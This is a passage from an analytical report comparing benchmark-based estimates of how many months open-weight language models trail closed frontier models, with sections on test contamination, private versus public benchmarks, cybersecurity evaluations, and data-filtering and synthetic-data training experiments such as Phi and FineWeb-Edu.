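| 140 | o1, Dec 2024 | DeepSeek R1-0528, May 2025 | 5.3 |
| 145 | o3, Apr 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, Nov 2025 | 6.7 |
| 150 | GPT-5, Aug 2025 | GLM-5.1, Apr 2026 | 8.0 |
| 155 | GPT-5.2 Pro, Dec 2025 | Kimi K3, Jul 2026 | 7.1 |

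The average lag is 6.2 months. The later lags are longer than the earlier ones, which fits the finding in *How far behind are open models?* that the gap was smallest around January 2025. But tiny differences in score can change individual lags. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp missed 145 by a hundredth of a point, and counting it would cut the lag at that score to 5.5 months. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, may have shortened the lag again, since it scored 157.3 only 4.4 months after GPT-5.4 Pro passed that level.

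The true lag could be longer than these figures for several reasons. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests (see the next section). Closed developers also don't always release their best models, and a model without enough public scores has no ECI. For example, Anthropic's Mythos Preview is missing from the list of record holders, although it produced one of the largest jumps in cyber capability that British government testers had seen.

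Some developers announce an open-weight model before they publish its weights, so using the announcement date makes its lag behind closed models look too short. RedMonk found that the delay between announcement and publication has been growing and that the reasons for it are shifting from safety reviews to commercial decisions, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*.

### The Artificial Analysis index gives the opposite trend

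*How far behind is open-source AI?* used Artificial Analysis's composite score to calculate the lag of 23 open-weight models, each of which outscored every earlier one. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and had fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026.

Recalculating three of those lags with the ECI reverses the trend:

| Open-weight model | Release | Lag on the Artificial Analysis index | Lag on the ECI |
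|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | Dec 2024 | 9.8 months | 3.4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Apr 2026 | 2.2 months | 8.5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Jun 2026 | 3.4 months | 6.9 months |

For DeepSeek V3, the ECI is probably the better guide. The version of the Artificial Analysis index used here contains only tests that are hard for today's models, so models from 2023 and early 2024 bunch together near the bottom, where small differences can change their order. The ECI includes older, easier tests that separate these models better. On a third composite, which gives a figure between the other two, the research firm SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o, released seven months earlier.

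The indices' disagreement about the 2026 models is harder to resolve. DeepSeek V4 Pro is level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the Artificial Analysis index. It scores 2.9 points lower on the ECI, but the 90 percent ranges overlap, so noise could explain part of the difference. GLM-5.2 equals GPT-5.4 on the Artificial Analysis index but trails it by 4.5 points on the ECI, where the ranges don't overlap, so noise is a less likely explanation. The choice of tests probably matters here, and GLM-5.2 apparently does relatively well on the tests Artificial Analysis uses.

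Neither index shows which tests best represent general capability. A claim that open-weight models have been closing in on the frontier since 2024 depends on using the Artificial Analysis index and accepting its scores for old models.

Gaps measured in score points swing even more. Epoch AI reported that in December 2024, OpenAI's o1 led the best downloadable model by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and 29 on a set of competition mathematics problems. About five weeks later, DeepSeek R1 cut the GPQA Diamond gap to 3 points. The average gap published by Mozilla moves just as abruptly. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* gives it as 8.04 points in January 2024, 0.5 that August, close to zero in February 2025 and 3.3 by mid-2026.

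### Estimates from late 2026

In September 2026, Mozilla estimated that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, using data from the research non-profit METR on the length of tasks that models can complete. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla calculated that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up within about eleven months. The ECI scores are not converging that quickly, so at least one of the rates probably won't hold. Mozilla advocates open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

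Sebastian Raschka, a language-model researcher, compares all models on a single fixed version of the Artificial Analysis index, which avoids one of the index's weaknesses. He counts each lag up to the day the open model's weights became public. Most lags are between two and six months, according to Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. The lags include 71 days for Llama 3.1-405B, 130 for DeepSeek R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

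Raschka's newest example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which on its release matched Claude Fable 5.1 after a lag of 64 days. A month later, on 3 December 2026, it was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days, counted from when Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level. By then Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368 on the index, compared with 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The lag in a particular field can differ from the general one. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes versions of the index that keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope but estimate a model's capability only from tests in one field. The cybersecurity version adds specialised tests that the general index lacks. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, led the open-weight models on that version in October 2026 and matched the closed frontier's level from 6 to 7 months earlier.

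AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found a similar lag in its cybersecurity tests. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 came out four months after a closed model with similar results on narrow tasks, and seven months after one with similar results on longer simulated attacks. Earlier open-weight models had trailed closed ones by six to ten months in the institute's internal evaluations.

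### The leading open-weight models are no longer small

Microsoft's Phi-4, a small model with about 15 billion parameters, had the highest ECI of any open-weight model for two weeks in December 2024, until DeepSeek released V3. The open-weight models that have led since then are far larger.

| Open-weight model | Release | Parameters (billions) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | Dec 2024 | 15 | 131.0 |
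| DeepSeek R1 | Jan 2025 | 671 | 139.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (July version) | Jul 2025 | 235 | 144.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Nov 2025 | about 1,000 | 146.1 |
| Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | at most about 2,900 (estimate) | 157.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Aug 2026 | 2,400 | 156.4 |

The parameter estimate for Kimi K3 comes from its file size. Tom's Hardware gives the size as 1.56 terabytes, in a format that uses about 0.53 bytes per parameter. This implies about 2.9 trillion parameters, or fewer if Moonshot AI stored parts of the model at higher precision. Mozilla's configuration for running it lists 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips used in data centres. Even GLM-5, which never led the ECI, has 744 billion parameters, according to *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*.

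Models that run on less hardware are further behind. In Mozilla's comparison on the Artificial Analysis index, the best open-weight model that fits on one server was 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor was 23 points below.

The ECI scores give a rough estimate of the lag in months. Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small, which fits on one high-end data-centre chip, scored 150.2 in July 2026, nine months after GPT-5 Pro reached that level. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, small enough for a consumer graphics card, scored 145.0 in April 2026, a year after o3. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 142.4 that month, more than 15 months after o1, although it had done much better on GPQA Diamond. On a broad set of tests, small models trail the frontier by about a year or more, roughly twice the lag of the largest open-weight models.

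## Tests that developers could not train on

Open-weight models trail closed ones by longer on private tests than on public ones. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on tests with freely available questions, and at 8 to 10 months on tests whose makers don't publish the questions. MMLU, GPQA Diamond and MedQA are all public, so the lags measured on them may be underestimates. Contamination probably accounts for some of the difference, but the private tests also contain harder tasks of a different kind.

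### Nine public tests and eight private ones

The study draws about 110 threshold crossings from 17 tests. The public ones are MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, three mathematics tests and two coding tests. The private ones include WeirdML, SimpleBench's everyday-reasoning questions, a test of reading long stories, and METR's measurements of the length of tasks a model can complete. The rest are two sets of FrontierMath problems and two versions of the ARC-AGI puzzles.

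In both groups of tests, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. The researchers take this agreement as a sign that the trend is real, because no test belongs to both groups. Epoch AI's four-month ECI estimate is at the low end of the range for public tests.

The WeirdML team had found a long lag on its own test a year earlier. DeepSeek's R1 slightly outscored o1-preview on GPQA Diamond four months after o1-preview came out. But on WeirdML, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025), neither R1 nor its May 2025 update caught up with OpenAI's o1 models. Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 then only roughly matched DeepSeek's models, so open models had still not caught up after 11 months.

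### Which way the study's weaknesses push

| Weakness | Tests affected | Effect on the measured lag |
|---|---|---|
| Developers reported many of the early scores themselves | mostly public | unclear, but shorter if only the open models' scores are self-reported |
| Claude Opus 4.7 judged which crossings to accept | both | unclear |
| Outside companies ran the open models | mostly private | longer |
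| Testers ran more closed models than open ones | both | longer |
| Closed developers had access to some private questions | private | longer |

The problem with self-reported scores is clearest on Humanity's Last Exam. The data contained almost no Chinese open models, so the researchers added five by hand from public or self-reported figures. Every case of an open model matching a frontier score on that exam depends on those figures. If the developers overstated them, the true public lag is longer than the measured one.

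Testers want to keep their questions secret, so some send them to a third-party company that hosts the model and promises not to retain data, rather than to a Chinese developer's own service. A faulty setup at such a company can lower a model's score slightly without anyone noticing.

Four of the eight private tests have also been partly exposed to developers of closed models. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. The ARC Prize Foundation has to send its "semi-private" puzzles to closed developers' services to test their models. If either kind of exposure raised closed models' scores, those models crossed thresholds too early and the measured lag is too long. The study gives no evidence that any developer trained on these questions.

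The lag also depends on which results are included. On ARC-AGI-2, the open-weight Kimi K2.5 matched a frontier score about ten months after it was first reached. A reader pointed out that a US government agency had since measured 46 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which would have added shorter lags, some of about five months. The researchers left that score out because the agency ran the test differently, but they agreed that scores like it could affect the result. They published their data and the reasons for each decision so that others can recalculate the lag with different choices.

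Most of these problems make the private lag look too long or the public lag look too short, so the true difference is probably smaller than the roughly four months the study found.

Even a corrected difference would not measure contamination alone, because most of the public tests are exams with short answers, while several of the private ones involve puzzles, research-level mathematics or long tasks. The study's "reasoning" category has the longest lag, but all three of its tests are private. With so few tests, the study cannot separate the effect of secrecy from that of task type.

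### Contamination and ordinary practice

A contaminated model was trained on the test question or a close copy of it, so it may be recalling the answer. A model trained on similar questions still has to apply what it learned to a new one. Google and Tether both trained their medical models on MedQA's official training questions, which is legitimate. But this kind of training can raise scores on one style of question more than it improves general ability.

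A developer can tune a model to a public test without training it on the questions, for example by trying several mixtures of training data and keeping whichever scores best. The model's score then partly reflects the developer's repeated attempts. A private test prevents developers from training on its questions and makes this kind of tuning harder, but they can still train on tasks of the same general type.

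A simple formula gives a sense of how much copying would be needed to explain the public lag. Suppose a model can answer a share p of the questions without help, and has memorised the answers to a randomly chosen share c of the test:

score = p + c × (1 − p)

A model that can answer 70 percent of a test's questions unaided would score 73 percent if it had memorised a tenth of the test. On GPQA Diamond, where the best score rose by about 2.3 points a month between mid-2023 and mid-2025, those 3 points would shorten the lag by 1.3 months. Shortening it by four months would take about 9 points, or memorising nearly a third of the test, assuming the frontier models had memorised none of it. Memorisation on that scale is possible, but a smaller amount combined with practice and tuning seems more likely.

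Newly written questions allow a more direct check. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI had people write about 1,200 school mathematics problems, called GSM1k, to match the style and difficulty of the public GSM8K. A model that had learned this kind of mathematics, rather than memorised the public problems, should score about the same on both. The leading closed models nearly did, but several families of smaller models, including Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's, did consistently worse on the new problems. The largest drop in the revised version of the paper was about 8 points. Even the models with large drops could solve many of the new problems, so memorisation explained only part of their GSM8K scores.

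An 8-point drop is larger than the 5-point thresholds used to measure lags, so contamination can make a small model appear to catch up sooner than it does. But GSM1k covers only school mathematics and models from 2024 or earlier, and the effect on other exams could be larger or smaller.

Results from a rewritten MMLU are harder to interpret. In 2024, Microsoft researchers built MMLU-CF from new questions on similar subjects, rewording them and shuffling the answer options. GPT-4o scored about 73 percent, 14 points below its MMLU score, so either the new questions are harder or frontier models had also benefited from contamination. A small model's drop is therefore evidence of extra contamination only if it is larger than the drop for frontier models. The altered medical questions described earlier have the same limitation, because they also change what the model has to do.

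Filtering the training data doesn't always remove test questions. In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on reworded copies of MMLU's test questions. Its score rose to about GPT-4's level, and filters that look for matching strings of words missed the copies. The experiment shows how far contamination can raise a small model's score, but the contamination was deliberate, so the result is little evidence of how often it happens by accident.

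*How far behind are open models?* suggests that the lag on real work may be even longer than the lag on private tests. Developers tend to train on tasks whose answers a program can check, and benchmarks contain many such tasks. Large closed developers probably also have more varied data and more feedback from business customers. The researchers call this speculation, and their data cannot test it.

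### The same models on public and private tests

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gives the same models both public and non-public tests. CAISI (2026) found that the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

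CAISI and DeepSeek used different tests, and CAISI had committed to its list of tests before seeing the results. The six-month difference does not mean that DeepSeek reported false scores, and CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA Diamond.

CAISI combines the results using a simpler version of the ECI's method that gives every question the same slope. On the resulting scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times V4 Pro's odds. On a task that V4 Pro solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

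The results on individual tests include an informative comparison with GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller closed model from OpenAI:

| Test | Subject | Access | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | science | public | 90% | 87% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | science | public | 74% | 74% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | software | public | 74% | 73% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | cybersecurity | public | 32% | 32% | 71% |
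| PortBench | software | private | 44% | 41% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | puzzles | semi-private | 46% | no score | 79% |

V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on the public software test and by 34 on PortBench, in which models rewrite programs in another programming language. DeepSeek could have inflated V4 Pro's public score by training on the test, but then V4 Pro should also have trailed GPT-5.4 mini, a closed model with a similar public score, on PortBench. Instead, the two scored within 3 points of each other on every test in the table that they both took, including PortBench. Both developers could have trained on the public test, but the results give no reason to suspect DeepSeek more than OpenAI.

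The gap depends on the kind of task as well as on secrecy. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, V4 Pro trailed by 39 points, more than on either of the private tests. Followers do relatively well on exams and relatively badly on longer practical tasks, whether or not the questions are secret.

CAISI had found the same pattern in 2025 with tests that were all or mostly public. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20 percent more software and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek V3.1, the widest gap in any field. The open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking came out in November 2025, three months after GPT-5. In CAISI's tests, it was half a point behind GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro and 3 points behind on GPQA Diamond, but 7 points behind on SWE-Bench Verified and 33.5 points behind on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises.

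An open model could outscore an older closed model on an exam and still trail it on practical tasks. Kimi K2 Thinking beat Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, by 5 points on the GPQA Diamond exam but lost to it by more than 10 points on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests software engineering.

GLM-5.2 gave similar results in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it level with the closed model Claude Opus 4.8 on GPQA Diamond, at 91.4 percent against 90.9, but 19 points behind on PortBench. Tom's Hardware, citing Mozilla's figures, reported that it was only about four points behind Opus 4.8 on Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

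Overall, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. That gap is two months shorter than the one CAISI found for V4 Pro, but the tests changed, so the difference doesn't show that open models were catching up. CAISI's main calculation for V4 Pro included the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, on which V4 Pro did badly, while the one for GLM-5.2 had no abstract reasoning category.

Where the two composite indices disagree, these results also favor the longer lags. CAISI's lags for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 are close to those on the ECI and much longer than those on the Artificial Analysis index. The ECI and CAISI use similar statistical methods and share some tests, so their agreement is not fully independent.

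CAISI downloaded the weights of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and ran them on servers it controlled, so poor hosting by a third party cannot explain the lags it found. It also used Z.ai's recommended prompt for mathematics, because scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it.

CAISI has a stake in its results. It compares American with Chinese models rather than closed with open ones, and in NIST's announcement the US commerce secretary used its findings to argue that American AI "dominates". The comparison is still relevant to open models because almost all the leading open-weight models since 2025 have been Chinese. For the period after July 2024, *How far behind are open models?* found nearly the same lags when it counted only Chinese open models as when it counted all open models.

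### A composite index with more private tests

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond from its index as saturated and gave more weight to held-out tests "to prevent gaming" (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 5 of the index, announced in late October, takes 60 percent of its weight from tests with private questions or answers. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the score gap between the best closed and open-weight models widened from 3 points to 12.

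Secrecy can't explain all of that increase. New or revised tests make up 65 percent of the new index, including a private coding test and a set of scientific tasks that models carry out on a computer. Both involve the kind of practical work that open models had already done poorly on in CAISI's public tests. The new index therefore shows that the old one overrated open models, but not how much of this came from training on public questions.

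The 12-point gap favors open models by counting Kimi K3.1 Pro as one, although Moonshot AI had not yet released its weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, and the leading closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. In a later ranking in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 and Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. The gap widened to 18 points mostly because the newer closed model was better.

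### Lags on particular tasks

Cybersecurity has the most independent measurements of any field. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier closed models on 70 short tasks and several long exercises on simulated networks.

The lag of 4 to 7 months that AISI reports, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025, is based on GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. It was more than seven months behind on the long exercise that AISI describes in detail, because it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier itself.

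AISI treats the long exercises as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also made no special effort to get the best results from the open models, so their true lag may be slightly shorter. CAISI separately matched GLM-5.2's cybersecurity results with those of Claude Opus 4.6, as AISI had done on short tasks.

AISI warned that the shorter lag could not be used to predict how long open models would take to repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that in July, Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps in the same long exercise. GLM-5.2 had averaged 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole exercise in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the most reliable closed models. The two institutes did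 not convert these scores into a lag in months.

In October, Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* put GLM-5.3's lag on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index at 6 to 7 months. AISI's range in July was almost the same, so it is unclear whether the cybersecurity lag is still shrinking.

Epoch AI found a similar lag on a task very different from both exams and cybersecurity. It tested whether models could reason about assembling IKEA furniture, using 60 photos from three builds. The best score rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months, an average of 5.2 points a month, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months. At that rate, a seven-month lag corresponds to a gap of about 36 points.

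The furniture test has so few photos that its scores are imprecise. If each photo counts as one question, a score of 80 percent has a standard error of about 5 points, which is equal to one month of progress at the frontier. Photos from the same build are also likely to resemble each other, which makes the real uncertainty larger.

| Tester | Task | Open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
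| CAISI | five fields combined | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 |
| CAISI | four fields combined | GLM-5.2 | about 6 |
| CAISI | cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | about 4 |
| AISI | short cybersecurity tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | short cybersecurity tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 |
| AISI | long cybersecurity exercises | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 |
| Epoch AI | cybersecurity index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | furniture assembly | best open-weight models | about 7 |

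Most of these lags are shorter than the 8 to 10 months that *How far behind are open models?* found on private tests. One reason may be that testers picked the strongest new open models and measured them soon after release, when the lag is shortest.

Mozilla's estimate of 4.4 months is harder to reconcile with a long lag on private tests, because the study's private tests include METR's tasks. Mozilla fitted trend lines to METR's results, while the study recorded when models first crossed a given score. A reader of the study noted that Kimi K2, the last Chinese model METR had tested by then, performed about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR tested the November 2025 version of Kimi K2, which came out more than eight months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If METR has tested few open models since, Mozilla's shorter estimate depends heavily on the slope of its trend line.

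An open-weight model also scored highest on a test that nobody could have trained on. The Israeli security company A Security built new web applications with planted flaws and had seven models look for the flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of them in every run. GLM-5.3, also open-weight, and Google's closed Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86 percent per run, and the other four closed models found fewer.

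Each application had only 14 flaws, so the difference between 93 and 86 percent is one flaw. The closed models came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, with none from Anthropic, and at least one was from a cheaper line. All seven models worked inside A Security's own system, which may have made up for weak planning that AISI's long exercises expose. The result shows that open-weight models can match some current closed models on new questions, but it doesn't measure how far they lag behind the frontier.

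## Training experiments with filtered and synthetic data

Better training text can raise a small model's exam score as much as extra parameters would. In a comparison by NVIDIA, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 43 percent on MMLU when trained on one collection of text and 59 percent when trained on another. Scores on eight of the other nine tests changed by less than 6 points, so part of the MMLU gain is probably specific to certain kinds of question.

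Finished models such as Phi-3-mini and PaLM differ in size, in the amount and kind of training text, and in later training, so comparing their scores doesn't show what the text contributed. A controlled experiment keeps the number of parameters, the architecture and the number of training tokens fixed, so any difference in score beyond chance comes from the text. Developers improve the text by filtering out poor pages or by adding synthetic data, which another model writes.

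### Phi-1 and textbooks for Python

Microsoft's Phi series did most to popularise training on filtered and synthetic data. Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced phi-1, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that writes Python code, in *Textbooks Are All You Need*. They argued that most code on the web is hard to learn from because it depends on other files, only sets options, or has its logic inside undocumented functions.

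Phi-1 was trained on about 6 billion tokens of existing code and up to 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks written by GPT-3.5. To select the code, GPT-4 rated about 100,000 samples by how useful they would be to a student learning basic coding, and a small classifier trained on those ratings filtered the rest. The last stage of training used 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions, also written by GPT-3.5.

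The main difficulty with the synthetic text was making it varied. A model simply asked to write a textbook tends to repeat the same concepts with minor changes. Gunasekar and colleagues therefore varied the topic and intended reader in each textbook prompt, and the function name in each exercise prompt. They took the idea from TinyStories, an earlier project that had a model include randomly chosen words in each story.

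They measured the effect on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. A 350-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered code solved at most 12 percent, even after 200 billion tokens. Trained on filtered code, it reached 18 percent with well under half as much training, and adding the textbooks raised that to 20 percent. The exercises had a much larger effect, raising the small model to 45 percent and the 1.3-billion-parameter model from 29 to 51 percent. Each exercise requires writing a function that matches a written description, as do the HumanEval problems.

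Gunasekar and colleagues first checked for leaked test problems by searching for runs of 13 words shared between the training exercises and HumanEval. They found four matches, all false alarms. They then deleted every exercise that even loosely resembled a HumanEval problem, which removed 354,000 of the 880,000, and trained phi-1 again. Its score fell from 50.6 to 45.1 percent. StarCoder, an open-weight coding model with 15.5 billion parameters, scored 41.5 percent. Gunasekar and colleagues call phi-1's remaining lead large, although it amounts to six problems.

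Nearly all of phi-1's advantage over StarCoder came from problems that resembled its training exercises. Under the loosest definition of a close match, 116 problems had one, and on these the original phi-1 scored 59.5 percent and StarCoder 45.7 percent. On the other 48, phi-1 scored 29.2 percent and StarCoder 31.2 percent.

A separate team that had not seen the exercises also wrote 50 unusual new problems, and GPT-4 graded the answers. Phi-1 scored 52 percent and StarCoder 51. Gunasekar and colleagues call phi-1's score significantly higher, but a one-point difference doesn't support that. The two models seem about equally good at basic Python. Phi-1 is one-twelfth the size, so the result is still good evidence for the value of the data, though StarCoder also has to handle many other programming languages.

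### Phi-1.5 and the web-only comparison

In *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) extended the method to common sense and general knowledge. They picked 20,000 topics and generated about 20 billion tokens of textbook-like text, with samples of web pages in the prompts to add variety. The resulting model, phi-1.5, has the same design and size as phi-1. All its training text was synthetic except for 6 billion tokens of filtered code.

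They also trained one version of the model on only filtered web pages and code, and another on a mixture of web pages, code and synthetic text.

| Test | Filtered web only | Almost all synthetic (phi-1.5) | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 30.9% | 37.6% | 37.9% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 32.9% | 44.4% | 44.9% |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 60.4% | 73.4% | 74.0% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 47.8% | 47.6% | 48.4% |
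| GSM8K (school mathematics) | below 3% | 40.2% | 44.6% |

The synthetic text added nearly 7 points on MMLU and more than 11 on ARC-Challenge. The benefit extended beyond school subjects, with a gain of 13 points on WinoGrande, which tests identifying what an ambiguous word refers to. The synthetic text made almost no difference on HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most likely continuation of a short description.

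Phi-1.5 scored slightly higher on MMLU than Meta's first LLaMA-7B, which scored 35.2 percent with over five times as many parameters. If training compute is estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, phi-1.5 used about 1/36 as much as LLaMA-7B, not counting the compute used to generate its synthetic data. Phi-1.5 scored well below Llama 2 7B, which reached 45.3 percent.

The mixed model's small lead over phi-1.5 may come from longer training, since it trained on 300 billion tokens and phi-1.5 on 150 billion, counting repeats. The mathematics result needs the most caution, because Scale AI later tested Phi models on newly written problems and found that they did consistently worse on them than on GSM8K.

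Outsiders can't settle such doubts because Microsoft has not released the synthetic text. They can test the finished models, but they can't search the text for exam questions or train another model on it. For phi-1, Microsoft also withheld some details of how it generated the data, citing proprietary reasons.

### Phi-3-mini and phi-4

Phi-3-mini, the best-known success of the Phi series, scored 69 percent on MMLU with 3.8 billion parameters, up from 38 percent for phi-1.5. Microsoft credited the training data, but Phi-3-mini also trained on 3.3 trillion tokens and used 64 times as much compute as phi-1.5. Without a model of the same size trained on ordinary web text, it is unclear how much the data contributed.

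The larger Phi-3 models give a rough idea of how much extra parameters raise scores. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* lists scores of 75 percent for a 7-billion-parameter version and 78 percent for a 14-billion-parameter version, both trained on 4.8 trillion tokens. The 7-billion version scored 6 points higher than Phi-3-mini, with nearly twice the parameters and about 45 percent more training text.

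Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Phi-4 Technical Report* that earlier Phi models largely imitated GPT-4. But they write that phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, substantially surpasses its teacher, GPT-4o, on science and mathematics questions, including GPQA. Epoch AI's data fit the GPQA claim, with phi-4 scoring above 50 percent on GPQA Diamond and GPT-4o scoring 49 percent.

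A student model can beat its teacher if its training text is better than the teacher's usual first answer. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), Microsoft generated phi-4's data with several cooperating models and had them revise their own output. When careful reasoning can produce the answer, revision can remove errors the teacher would make in a single attempt. Abdin and colleagues argue that phi-4's results go beyond distillation.

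Phi-4 was small but took a lot of compute to train. According to the survey, it was trained on 9.8 trillion tokens over 21 days, using 1,920 Nvidia H100 chips, or nearly a million chip-hours. The compute rule gives 8.2 × 10²³ operations, 11 times as many as for Phi-3-mini and more than for the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla.

Revision helps less with facts, because a model can't work out a date or name it never learned. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) notes that phi-4's developers acknowledge limited factual grounding and a higher risk of invented answers. Phi-3-mini's poor recall on TriviaQA showed the same weakness.

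Microsoft blamed that Phi model's weak trivia scores on its limited capacity, but the choice of text may also matter, since textbooks explain general principles and leave out most of the names, places and events needed to answer trivia questions. The Phi results can't separate the two causes. If capacity is the main cause, better data will help small models catch up on reasoning questions sooner than on recall.

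### How FineWeb-Edu filters the web

Microsoft and Meta both used language models to select educational web pages, for Phi-3 and Llama 3, but kept the results private. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, built a public equivalent at Hugging Face. They started from FineWeb, a cleaned collection of 15 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, and filtered it in four steps:

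1. Llama 3 70B, a large open-weight model, graded 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, adding up points criterion by criterion. The prompt told it to think of primary and middle-school teaching, so that it wouldn't favor highly technical pages.
2. A much smaller model turned each page into a list of numbers that represents its content. A linear regression then learned to predict the grades from these numbers, using 410,000 of the graded pages.
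3. Penedo and colleagues checked the predictions against the other 50,000 pages. The classifier had an F1 score of 82 percent, a measure that falls both when it keeps pages it should drop and when it drops pages it should keep.
4. They ran the classifier on all of FineWeb and dropped every page with a rounded score below 3. The remaining 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9 percent of the original, became FineWeb-Edu.

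Running the classifier took 6,000 chip-hours, less than 1 percent of the chip-hours used to train phi-4. The small classifier is useful because a large model would have needed far more chip-hours to process every page.

To measure the filter's benefit, Penedo and colleagues trained identical models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each collection. Filtering raised the MMLU score from 33 to 37 percent and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46 to 57 percent. Since guessing alone yields 25 percent on MMLU, the model's margin over chance on that test rose by half, from 8 points to 12.

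The reduction in training text was larger. The FineWeb-Edu model reached 33.6 percent on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, slightly above the plain FineWeb model's final score after 350 billion. A model trained on Matrix, the next best public dataset on MMLU, needed 300 billion tokens to reach about the same score. For a model of fixed size, compute is proportional to the number of training tokens, so the filter cut the compute needed for this low score by a factor of eight or nine.

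### DataComp-LM and Nemotron-CC

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) sets up a standard contest for training data. Participants select text from a pool of 240 trillion tokens, train a model with a fixed recipe, and test it on 53 tasks. Li, Fang and colleagues ran 416 experiments themselves. Selections that did well with small models generally did well with 7-billion-parameter models too, so experiments with small models are a useful guide to larger ones.

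Their best filter was a simple classifier based on words and pairs of words. Its examples of good text were instructions with model answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain language. The filter kept the top 10 percent of pages and beat filters that used a language model to rate each page. Human quality ratings were a poor guide to which pages help a model. When only the filter changed, the MMLU score of a 7-billion-parameter model ranged from 35 to 44 percent.

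After training on 280 billion tokens, 7-billion-parameter models scored 50.8 percent on MMLU with the resulting collection, DCLM-Baseline, and 37.3 percent with FineWeb-Edu. Meta's Llama 2 7B had scored 45.8 percent in the same tests after training on 2 trillion tokens, about seven times as many.

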